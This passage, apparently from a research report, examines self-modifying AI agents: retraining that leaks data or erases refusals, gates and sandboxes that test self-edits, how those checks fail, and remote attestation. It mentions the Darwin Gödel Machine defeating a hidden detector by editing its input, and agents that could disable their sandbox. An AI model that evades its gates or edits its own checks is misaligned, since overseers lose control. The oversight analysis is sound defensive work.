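In a further experiment, Irregular found that a retrained model could memorise sensitive data and repeat it even after losing access to the source. Suppose an agent takes its training examples from the application's logs, and one entry contains a customer's address. Training makes the model more likely to produce that text, so it may later give the address to someone who isn't allowed to read the logs. Deleting the log entry doesn't remove the address from the model's weights.

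The researchers also showed that when an agent retrained its own model, the model lost a refusal it had learned. Shao and colleagues had seen similar losses after retraining on data that looked harmless. An agent that checks only whether the kelp queries are now correct would have no reason to notice the loss.

Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model, because they all loaded the new checkpoint. Editing the application's prompt would have affected only that application. If a customer-service chatbot ran on the same model, it could now disclose the address and answer requests it used to refuse, even though its own code, prompt and settings hadn't changed. Its maintainers would probably look for the fault there rather than in the model.

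Reloading the old checkpoint would undo the change for all services at once, if somebody had kept a copy. An owner can usually download a public model again, but not one the organisation had customised itself.

### Why a change to weights is hard to review

Suppose the agent had fixed the application by editing its prompt. A comparison of the two versions might look like this:

```
- Translate the request into a query.
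+ Translate the request into kelp.
+ To add a column, use derive(name=expression).
```

A reviewer can't be certain how the model will respond to the new lines, but can at least see that they concern kelp and columns. For comparison, here is a change to an imaginary layer with only four weights:

```
before:  1.00   2.00        after:  0.910  1.868
         3.00   4.00                2.880  3.824
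```

All four numbers are slightly smaller, and a reviewer can't connect that with columns, addresses or refusals. The change does follow a simple rule:

W_new = W − α · u · uᵀ · W

Here W is the table of weights, α is 0.05 and u is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The rule reduces the layer's output along that direction by 5%. To find out what the direction does in the model, a reviewer normally still has to run the model and observe how its behaviour changes.

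Even a small edit to a real model changes too many numbers for a person to read. According to Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026), OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. That is only 0.016% of the model, but a printout of the changes would fill about 2,600 pages at 50 weights to a page. Ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly every weight.

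Another AI model might eventually help with the review. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that Astra could identify from raw weights what small neural networks had learned to do, and that a 27-billion-parameter open model on his laptop did the same for one of the examples. But these networks played simplified computer games on a 10-by-10 grid, and detecting a lost refusal from billions of weights is a much harder task.

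Willison also cites two critics of the research. Matthew Honnibal calls it misleading because it mixes reading raw weights with running code to analyse them. Sean Goedecke argues that Astra's edit of the Qwen model followed the steps a human researcher would take. These objections weaken the claim that models have a special ability to read weights. They matter less to an owner, who would accept a reviewer that used ordinary analysis code if it worked.

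If the agent kept the training data and script, they are for now easier to review than the weights. A reviewer could spot the customer's address in the data. The lost refusal is harder to predict, because examples that look harmless can cause it. The owner therefore has to test the new model on more than kelp. If other services share the model, the tests should also cover what those services depend on. Tests will still miss any behaviour that nobody thought to check.

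### Systems that change weights on purpose

*SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its scaffold (its prompts, tools and control code) and then adjusts its weights by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Compared with changing the scaffold alone, adjusting the weights as well raised the score on a legal test of classifying charges by 16 percentage points, cut the running time of programs for graphics processors by 19%, and improved noise removal in single-cell biology data by 19%.

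These gains help explain why an agent might reasonably prefer retraining to another round of prompt edits. However, they were measured on the tasks the system was adapting its weights for, so they can't show whether the model got worse at other tasks. Like most self-improvement loops, the method also needs an automatic score.

Retraining a model usually takes more memory than running it, because the computer has to store gradients and other intermediate results as well as the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this extra memory use by asking models to edit their own weights directly and blocking the calculations that training requires. Each model could run Python code on its weights, inspect its internal values as it processed text, and compare its edited and unedited versions on mathematics problems.

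The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, often failed to finish its answers. It once repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. During one session, it compared its internal values for 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had not. It used the average difference as a direction, like u in the small example above, and weakened that direction by 5% in two tables of weights in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small and barely statistically significant gain.

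The researchers then added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a particular type. It raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use kept rising over these sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. If the sessions were independent, three edits of different quality would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. So although the result is good evidence that a model can fix a fault in its own weights, it does little to show that such fixes accumulate.

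The researchers also damaged a copy of each model by overwriting eight rows of one weight table with noise, then asked the intact model to repair the copy.

| Model size | Result of editing its own weights | Accuracy of the damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing after any tested edit, then withdrew them all | 0% |
| 9 billion | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
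| 27 billion | Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session | 33.0% |

The 27-billion-parameter model identified the damaged table because the largest weight in it was 1,397 times the median. It capped extreme values there and in 19 other tables. The repaired copy reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, the copy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes together lowered accuracy. The model's tests had correctly shown that the repair as a whole was an improvement, but they had not detected the harm from those 19 changes.

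The failures of the smaller models matter for home use because many owners can't run anything larger. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that left it unable to solve a single test problem. Even an inattentive owner would notice that, but damage to the model's refusals would be much easier to miss, and a mathematics test wouldn't detect it.

All of these results come from one family of models. The researchers asked for the edits and supplied suitable tools, including a function that weakens a chosen direction, so the experiment provides no evidence that agents would edit their weights this way during ordinary work. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU, but the model's weights alone need 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is more memory than a gaming card has.

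Fan and colleagues say that such edits can be read and "taken back like a commit", a commit being one recorded change in a project's version history. An owner who keeps the old weights can undo an edit, but may not be able to predict its effects by reading it. "Add 0.5 to this setting in every layer" is clear, but a reader couldn't have told from it that the model would finish more of its mathematics answers, or what else it might do differently. The researchers themselves want somebody to evaluate every new model for safety as well as performance, and a person to confirm it before use.

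### Permission to train and permission to replace

Irregular recommends controls on deciding whether changing the model is part of the agent's task and whether the resulting model is fit for use. Training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering work, but an agent that can do both can make a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

Removing the training tools is a simple but weak precaution. Access to them did make agents more likely to propose retraining, but a capable agent with internet access can often reinstall them, and direct edits don't need them. Removing them also prevents useful work, since fine-tuning may be the best way to teach a model about kelp.

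Controlling deployment is more dependable. The owner can let the agent train a separate copy of the model, then test that copy and decide whether any service should load it. This works only if the agent cannot overwrite the checkpoint in use or change the setting that selects it. An unsandboxed OpenClaw agent could normally do both on a computer that also ran its model.

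## Checks an owner can place on self-modification

An owner can let an agent rewrite itself and still control which changes it keeps. The agent proposes an edit, and a gate, a checking program that the agent can't alter, tests the edit and applies it only if it passes. Gates that researchers built in 2026 caught many bad edits that looked like improvements. But edits that pass individually can still make the agent worse in combination, and whoever administers the machine can remove the gate.

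### One edit through a layered design

On Monday, the OpenClaw agent saved the line "Answer supplier emails without asking first." In a default installation, the agent writes that line into USER.md and nothing checks it. In a layered design, the agent runs in a sandbox where it can read its live instructions but can write only to a working folder and a proposals folder. The operating system enforces this rule whenever the agent tries to open a file, so enforcement doesn't depend on what the model does. The agent has to leave the new line in the proposals folder.

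The live instructions, the gate, its test cases and the sandbox settings belong to a separate user account, and the agent doesn't have the password. That account also has to own everything else that affects the gate's result, because the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a hidden detector by editing the code that produced the detector's input.

The gate first checks that the proposal is a single line in a file the agent may propose changes to. It then runs the agent on stored past tasks, with and without the new line, in a copy that can't send real email. Suppose one stored task is a supplier's request for a higher price, which the agent originally forwarded to the owner. With the new line, the agent accepts the price itself, so the gate rejects the line. If no stored task involves a decision like this, the line passes.

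Either way, the gate writes the proposal, the test results and its decision to a log that the agent can't change. Each entry can also include a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Someone with full control of the machine could recompute them all, so the owner should keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else, such as on a phone.

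Before an accepted edit takes effect, the gate saves a dated copy of the agent's instructions, memory, tools, code and settings. The copy has to include memory because, as Tallam found, an agent that gets its old instructions back but keeps its new memories may not return to its old behaviour. Retrained weights can go through the same process, but the gate can evaluate them only by running the new model.

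Owners can already build the sandbox layer with free tools, though it takes some work. Winkler's *The Sandboxed Local Agent* explains how to do it on a Mac, using the open-source agent Qwen Code and a model that runs on the same machine. The sandbox uses a mechanism built into macOS, because a container or virtual machine would take memory that the model needs. The agent can read and write files only in a folder the owner chooses. The guide ends with tests for escapes through the network, file links and other programs. Winkler found a current security or design problem in every tool considered for the guide, including a sandbox flaw in Claude Code.

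### What four gates catch and miss

Four systems from 2026 place a check on an agent's changes to itself. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent write rules for itself after a failure. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit most of its scaffold, but not a protected kernel that grades its work. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent to rewrite OpenClaw's source code. Ma and colleagues (2026) propose ZoneClaw as a defence against false advice in an agent's memory.

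| System | What can change | What decides | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Written rules | Scores on past or later sessions | Hosted, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure for improving them | File rules, scores on two sets of tasks, a cost limit | Hosted, from Anthropic |
| MOSS | OpenClaw's source code | Code reviews, replayed failures, then the user | DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, for the agent |
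| ZoneClaw | Which memories can guide actions | A gatekeeper model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is hosted, and three others |

The gates run outside the model, so the same designs could work with a local one, but the results might differ.

The most useful thing a gate can test is whether an edit breaks something that used to work. When possible, the Self-Healing Harness tests each proposed rule by replaying up to three past failures and two protected cases, which are past sessions with results worth preserving. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures without lowering any score in any case by that much. The gate rejected 383 rules on this evidence. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case, so a gate that tested only for the fix would have accepted them. Because the harness replayed at most two protected cases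 each time, it probably missed other damage.

When a task can't be replayed, the Harness puts the rule into use and counts how often the failure recurs in the next three sessions, without checking for damage elsewhere. This method rejected no rules in the four runs that relied on it entirely. With an agent that has access to real email, it would also test any bad rule on real correspondents.

Agents with the Harness scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the gains may come from the rules rather than the gate. Agents with the Harness cost 1.72 times as much to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because they waited for an evaluation after every turn.

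MOSS replays failures but has no protected cases, so it could accept the kind of change that the Harness rejected 211 times. In its published test, it added 177 lines to OpenClaw, and the average score on four office tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. The changes were meant to fix those tasks, so the result can't show whether anything else got worse.

MOSS has the most complete procedure for installing a change and undoing it. It builds a new version of OpenClaw, tests it in isolated containers and asks for the user's consent before switching to it. It then checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If the new version doesn't pass three checks in a row, MOSS restores the last version that worked. These checks test whether the program is running, so an agent that runs properly but accepts bad prices would pass them. Restoring the old version leaves the user's memories and settings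 in place, including anything the faulty version wrote there. The user normally consents in conversation and the agent then issues the command, so the design seems to depend on the agent to ask first. In the published test, consent was automatic.

Ganesan's kernel is better protected from the agent. It rejects any edit that changes a kernel file, even by one byte, and it keeps some tests where no agent can read them. It also holds back any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 until a person reviews it, because a gain that large may mean the agent has found a flaw in the test. But the gate has evaluated only one edit that the system wrote for itself, a set of four notes on research method. The notes raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other unchanged, but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. This single decision is little evidence of how well the gate separates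 good edits from bad.

The Infinity Machine also had a scoring error that protection from tampering couldn't prevent. In one run, an agent wrote a program to score sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order. The goal was to find a smaller network than the best known, which had 180 comparisons. The agent entered the score range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's tests, another agent's 23 attempts to fool the program, and a separate check of the final answer all missed the error. The program scored research results, not edits to the agent, but an owner's gate could have the same fault.

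ZoneClaw checks where a memory came from and what supports it. It divides memory into a fixed policy from the user, trusted memory, and an untrusted zone for claims from emails and websites. The part of the agent that acts can't read the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if the policy or existing trusted memory supports it. Successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent still did what the user asked in 458 trials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent stored the attacker's claim in 119 of 120 trials but never moved it to trusted memory. In a separate test, the gatekeeper accepted the harmless facts in all 30 trials, which shows that it doesn't simply refuse everything.

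Ma and colleagues enforce these divisions through each role's instructions and tool permissions, not through the operating system. ZoneClaw also wouldn't necessarily stop the supplier line, because the agent added it after misunderstanding the owner's words, and ZoneClaw is designed to trust the owner.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose that a gate is good enough for each accepted edit to have only a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. After 200 edits, the chance of at least one harmful edit is

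1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. An agent that keeps one edit a day would reach 200 in under seven months.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because the same agent writes all the edits and the same gate checks them. Suppose instead that the gate has a 10% chance of having a blind spot. If it has one, a tenth of accepted edits are harmful, and otherwise none are. Each edit still has a 1% chance of being harmful. The chance of any harm in 200 edits is now only about 10%, but if harm does occur, about 20 edits will be harmful instead of one or two. An owner who finds one bad edit should therefore suspect the others that passed the same test.

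The independence assumption also leaves out edits that are harmless alone but harmful together. Two hundred edits form 19,900 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, the agent will have about two conflicts on average.

The Self-Healing Harness provides some evidence of such an effect. On a set of app-based tasks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna started 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every established rule had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another or taken up too much of the model's attention. The Harness also re-tests all active rules together on its stored cases, but it looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, and this decline consisted of small drops across many tasks. Such a decline isn't inevitable, since an agent running another model on the same tasks went from 10 rules to 47 and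 stayed ahead. An owner could still reasonably limit the number of rules and occasionally compare the agent with its original version on new tasks.

An owner can also use statistics to control errors over a whole run instead of one edit at a time. To keep the total risk over 200 edits to at most 5%, an owner could allow each edit a risk of 0.025%, since 200 × 0.025% = 5%. This limit holds even if the errors are related. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to limit the chance of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement. However, very few edits pass. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two versions of the check. One accepted nothing in 30 runs, and the other accepted three edits in total.

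Gao and colleagues limit the share of accepted edits that are bad, which is less strict. Their gate, TRUST, starts by dividing an error budget of 0.30 across 30 rounds, which gives the first round 0.01. It accepts the first edit if a running measure of evidence reaches 1/0.01 = 100. If that edit passes, the second needs only about 50, because one mistake would now be a smaller share of the accepted edits. A language model adjusts these amounts according to how promising each edit looks.

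Across six combinations of model and test, 45.59% of the edits accepted by a simple gate, which took any edit that raised the score, brought no improvement on new questions. With TRUST, the share was 2.78%. The final agents performed similarly, with average gains of 24.8 points under TRUST and 23.6 under the simple gate, so the simple gate is almost as good for an owner who cares only about performance. The difference in bad edits matters more for oversight, because a useless edit that passes on a lucky score may also have effects that the test doesn't measure. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured result. At these settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted edits will lower the score by 10 points or more. It also depends on a correction for reusing test questions, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the correction's exact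 value from data.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some people argue that gates on self-modification can't work even in principle, because of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, whether it has the property.

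In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the same reasoning to a program's visible actions. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the owner's files. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M in isolation and then deletes the files if M finishes. Checking the second program would therefore show whether M finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

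Even a short program can be hard to certify as safe. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program could search for an exception and delete the files if it finds one. To certify this program as safe, a gate would have to prove the conjecture.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from such results that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system capable of open-ended self-modification. This is right if it means that no single checker can judge every such system correctly. It doesn't rule out an owner restricting an agent to edits that a gate can check.

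A gate can accept the edits it can verify and reject the rest, including any that take too long to check. Linux's eBPF verifier, for example, lets users load a small program into the core of the operating system only if it can prove the program safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof of safety that a simple checker can confirm. Both methods reject some safe programs, so neither contradicts Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly.

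Any gate that never accepts an unsafe program must also fail to accept some safe ones. For each such gate, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the gate fails to accept and that is not much longer than the gate itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves so that it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A gate that rejected every update would never make a harmful mistake, but it would also block every improvement.

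A time limit makes it possible in principle to check a program's behavior, but the check can still be slow. A gate can check whether a program deletes files within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster on every program. Among 2.2 million short random programs, though, running each for 128 steps caught every violation the study identified. The hard cases are programs designed to defeat the checker, but a self-improvement loop may also find the gate's weaknesses simply by searching for higher scores.

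For an agent built on a language model, the bigger difficulty is deciding what to verify. A gate can prove that an edit adds one line to USER.md and changes no other file, but it has no comparable way to prove that the model will handle suppliers sensibly after reading that line. Computing the model's reply to one prompt is easy, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The gate can test only a small sample of these and may miss one that the model handles badly. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while the agent's true quality falls.

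*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares gates that classify edits with gates that verify them. Under the error budgets it treats as most relevant in practice, only verifiers can keep total errors low indefinitely while continuing to accept useful edits. An owner can therefore verify properties that have precise definitions, such as which files an edit touches and which permissions it changes, and use tests for the rest.

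### What the design can do for each kind of owner

These layers help a cooperative owner most, but only if the agent has no administrator rights. An agent with those rights can switch off the sandbox, replace the gate and delete the saved copies. Owners may grant these rights for convenience, for example by entering a password when the agent asks for it in order to install a program. The Self-Healing Harness assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate, so its results don't show how well the gate would stop an agent that was.

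Inattentive owners won't set up these checks, so any protection they have will come from the software's defaults. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox by default, with the instruction files read-only, would protect these owners. But it would also stop the agent from rewriting itself when its owner asks, and being able to do so is part of the agent's appeal. A proposals folder would preserve most of that ability.

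Automatic dated copies of the agent's files and a log outside its reach would be easy defaults because they don't slow the agent down. Dated copies of SOUL.md were the main evidence missing from the matplotlib case. Replaying old tasks before every edit is much harder to make a default, because many owners would turn off a feature that made their agent several times slower. On a home computer, the replays would also compete with the agent for the same graphics card. A reasonable compromise would be to replay tasks overnight and ask the owner immediately only about edits that give the agent new permissions. The gate could reliably detect changes to permission settings, but it would need a language model to recognise that an instruction such as "Answer supplier emails without asking first" grants a permission, and the model could miss it.

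New defaults wouldn't apply to old installations or OpenClaw's many derivatives, but a default is probably the only one of these measures that can reach an owner who isn't paying attention.

None of these layers restrains an uncooperative owner. Whoever administers the machine can disable the sandbox, edit the gate's thresholds, rewrite the log or install a version of the software without them. The owner could also leave the gate's files in place but not run it, so an outsider would need proof from the machine that the gate was running.

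## Remote attestation and controls built into chips

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. A security chip signs a summary of the software with a key that the owner can't normally extract. In principle, an outsider could use this to confirm that a home computer has loaded a gate. But few home computers have the hardware to protect a running AI model, and a self-modifying agent keeps changing what the chip would have to measure. US lawmakers want location checks on advanced AI chips, but these are meant to catch smuggling and wouldn't show what an agent is doing.

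### One attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against approved values, and a relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to grant access. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

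Suppose a supplier takes orders from an owner's agent only if an approved gate checks the agent's edits to itself. The exchange could go like this:

1. The supplier's server sends the owner's computer a nonce, n, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The computer retrieves its measurement, m, a fingerprint of the software it loaded. At start-up, built-in code measured the program that loads the operating system, that program measured the operating system, and the operating system measured the gate.
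3. The security chip signs the nonce and the measurement together with its private key, k, and the computer sends back the result, Sign_k(n, m).
4. The server checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that m matches the approved value. If all three checks pass, it accepts the order.

The measurement is built up in the same way as the fingerprints in a gate's log:

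m_new = H(m_old, H(next program))

Changing any program in the sequence changes the final value. Each program has to measure the next one before starting it, because a program that ran before being measured could hide its presence.

Without the nonce, the owner could record one good reply, replace the gate and keep sending the old reply. But the nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The measurement in this example was taken at the last restart, which may have been weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence.

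### Which machines can do this

Most recent Windows PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements and signs them. Windows 11 officially requires one. A TPM can help prove which operating system a PC started, but it doesn't protect programs once they are running. An owner with administrator rights can usually alter a gate in memory after the PC has measured it.

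A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives stronger protection. The processor isolates a program, encrypts its memory and keeps out even the operating system and its administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, but both are features of server processors. Intel has dropped SGX, an older kind of TEE, from its newer consumer processors. Apple's devices have a Secure Enclave for keys and fingerprints, but owners can't load their own agent into it.

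Because a local model usually runs on a GPU, the GPU needs protection too. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an NVIDIA data-centre GPU answers a challenge by putting the nonce and its evidence in a report, which it signs with its own key. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), protecting the GPU also requires a TEE on the computer's main processor. So an owner can't get full protection just by adding a suitable card to an ordinary PC.

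| Hardware | Where people use it | Support for attesting a running model |
|---|---|---|
| PC with a TPM | Homes and offices | No; it can attest start-up software |
| Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Servers | Yes, for a model on the processor |
| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200 | Data centres | Yes, with a suitable processor |
| NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition | Servers | Yes, with a suitable processor |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | Desks | No |
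| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | Not on NVIDIA's list |

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which names the individual GPUs the company has validated for protected containers, includes no gaming cards. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also treats consumer Blackwell cards as outside the reach of NVIDIA's attestation. NVIDIA's marketing can give a different impression, because *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090, as supported. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for running AI models locally, also lacks confidential computing, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

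Some methods don't need a protected GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a system in which an ordinary GPU does most of the computation and a TEE on the main processor checks the results before accepting them. This could verify a model on a gaming card, but gaming PCs generally also lack a processor TEE. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* instead identifies a GPU by small differences in timing and checks the machine's location on the network. That works on consumer cards, but it would identify the card, not the agent running on it.

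### When an agent edits its own prompt

A hash function is designed so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. If an agent deletes a full stop from its instructions, the new hash will be unrelated to the old one. A verifier that has only the hash can't distinguish a corrected typing error from an instruction to ignore the owner, so it has to either reject the agent or accept one in an unknown state.

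If the verifier left the agent's instructions and memory out of the measurement, the agent could rewrite all of them without affecting the result. Even a file that the machine measures at launch can change later. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful attestation as evidence that the machine "was launched with the approved software state". An OpenClaw agent that rewrote SOUL.md an hour after launch would still pass such a check.

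*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a strict check immediately before each run. The system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at setup, and blocks the run if anything differs. This suits a company that wants its agents to stay fixed, but a self-modifying agent could no longer run after the first edit to its prompt. The prototype is a simulation in which one program both runs and checks the agent, so it produces no signed evidence that could convince an outsider.

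*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests tying an agent's login credentials to its current prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change would cancel the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. But agents such as OpenClaw's write to memory all the time. Suppose a verifier serves 10,000 agents that each save five notes a day. If a person needs one minute to review each new state, the reviews would take 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Approving states in advance doesn't help much, because even 20 optional lines in a prompt allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

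The reviewers would also have to read people's notes to judge them. The obvious way to avoid both problems is to have an attested program on the owner's machine do the reviewing.

### Attesting the gate instead of the agent

*Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper about robots and other agents that continue to learn, describes the weakness of ordinary attestation: "the deployed mind is no longer the artefact that was attested". But a gate doesn't have to change when the agent does. If the gate runs in a TEE and treats the agent's files as data, its measurement stays the same through any number of edits to those files, so a verifier needs only one approved value.

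For each edit it accepts, the gate signs a record:

r_i = Sign_k(H(s_(i−1)), H(s_i), test results, decision)

Here s_i is the agent's complete state after edit i, including its instructions, memory, tools and model. The verifier checks the gate by remote attestation, then checks that each record starts from the state where the previous one ended and that the last record matches the agent now in use. It doesn't need to see the files, so the supplier in the earlier example could confirm that a new line in USER.md had passed the gate's tests without learning what the line said.

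The scheme can fail in at least two ways even when every signature is genuine. If something other than the gate loads the agent, the owner could show the supplier records of a carefully tested agent while running another. If the verifier doesn't keep the latest record it received, the owner could restore an old copy of the agent and its records, which would hide every change the agent had made to itself since that copy was saved.

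Even a complete set of records doesn't prove that the agent behaves well. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proposes a check of whether an agent's changes were authorised and followed a declared policy. It acknowledges that this can't guarantee that the agent follows its stored rules, and that an authentic record can contain false information. If an attacker's email leads an agent to save bad advice and the gate doesn't detect the problem, the gate will sign the edit, and the record will correctly show when the agent saved the advice and that the gate approved it.

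*Governable Individuals* proposes a less demanding approach than testing every edit. An authorised person must sign any change that widens the agent's permissions, and the system logs all other changes for later audit. A gate can enforce this rule well when permissions are settings in a file, but much less reliably when they are sentences such as the supplier line. *Governable Individuals* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on a sound way to determine an edit's effects, and nobody has one for instructions in ordinary language.

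### Prototypes and their costs

The closest prototype to an attested gate on a self-modifying agent is a wrapper for OpenClaw, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to let people who chat with somebody else's agent confirm that a guardrail, a program that checks requests and answers for safety, has run. The TEE measures the code of the wrapper and the guardrail, which is public. The agent's own prompts load afterwards and remain private. Each proof includes a hash of the request and the answer, so the owner can't attach it to a different answer.

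The guardrail checks what the agent says and does, not the edits it makes to itself. But the design shows that a fixed, attested program can wrap an agent whose contents the verifier doesn't know.

The prototype ran in a Nitro Enclave on a rented Amazon server and used OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.1, so it was not a local deployment, and a verifier has to trust Amazon. The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating: changing the guardrail's code (10 attempts), altering the signed document (100) and altering the answer (100). The check caught every attempt. Producing a proof took about a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Running inside the enclave added more delay.

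| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check on chat messages | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a chat answer | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts by web search | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a factual answer | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Response times varied a lot between requests, so these percentages are approximate. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a typical server that can run OpenClaw without one. For an agent that runs all month, that is about $140 instead of $8. Most of the difference comes from the memory the enclave needs to hold a complete small operating system.

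Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. In their test, the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a person could receive a valid proof with a harmful answer that the guardrail had missed. Since the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest owner can also experiment until something gets past it.

More important for self-modification, an agent that can run any command inside the enclave may be able to bypass its guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the agent's developer load only prompts, not executable code. Under that rule, an agent could still edit its instructions and memories, but it couldn't give itself new tools or rewrite its control code, as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Those changes would need a separate sandbox inside the enclave or a new approved measurement.

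Protecting the model slows it less than these enclave figures suggest, at least on the newest hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same B200 GPUs with protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed. Standard software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations, mainly because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the instructions were sent as one batch.

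Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower with protection on, so protection wouldn't make it impractical for an agent to retrain its model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, though NVIDIA reports similar ones. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed that the hardware was secure.

Attestation can also cover what an agent does instead of what it is. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026) built AEGIS to do this for agents on shared scientific supercomputers. Each agent gets a list of the folders, network addresses and tools that its task requires. A monitor on every machine signs reports of the agent's actions, and a central server compares them with the list. If the agent goes outside its limits, the system can slow it down, suspend it or end its job.

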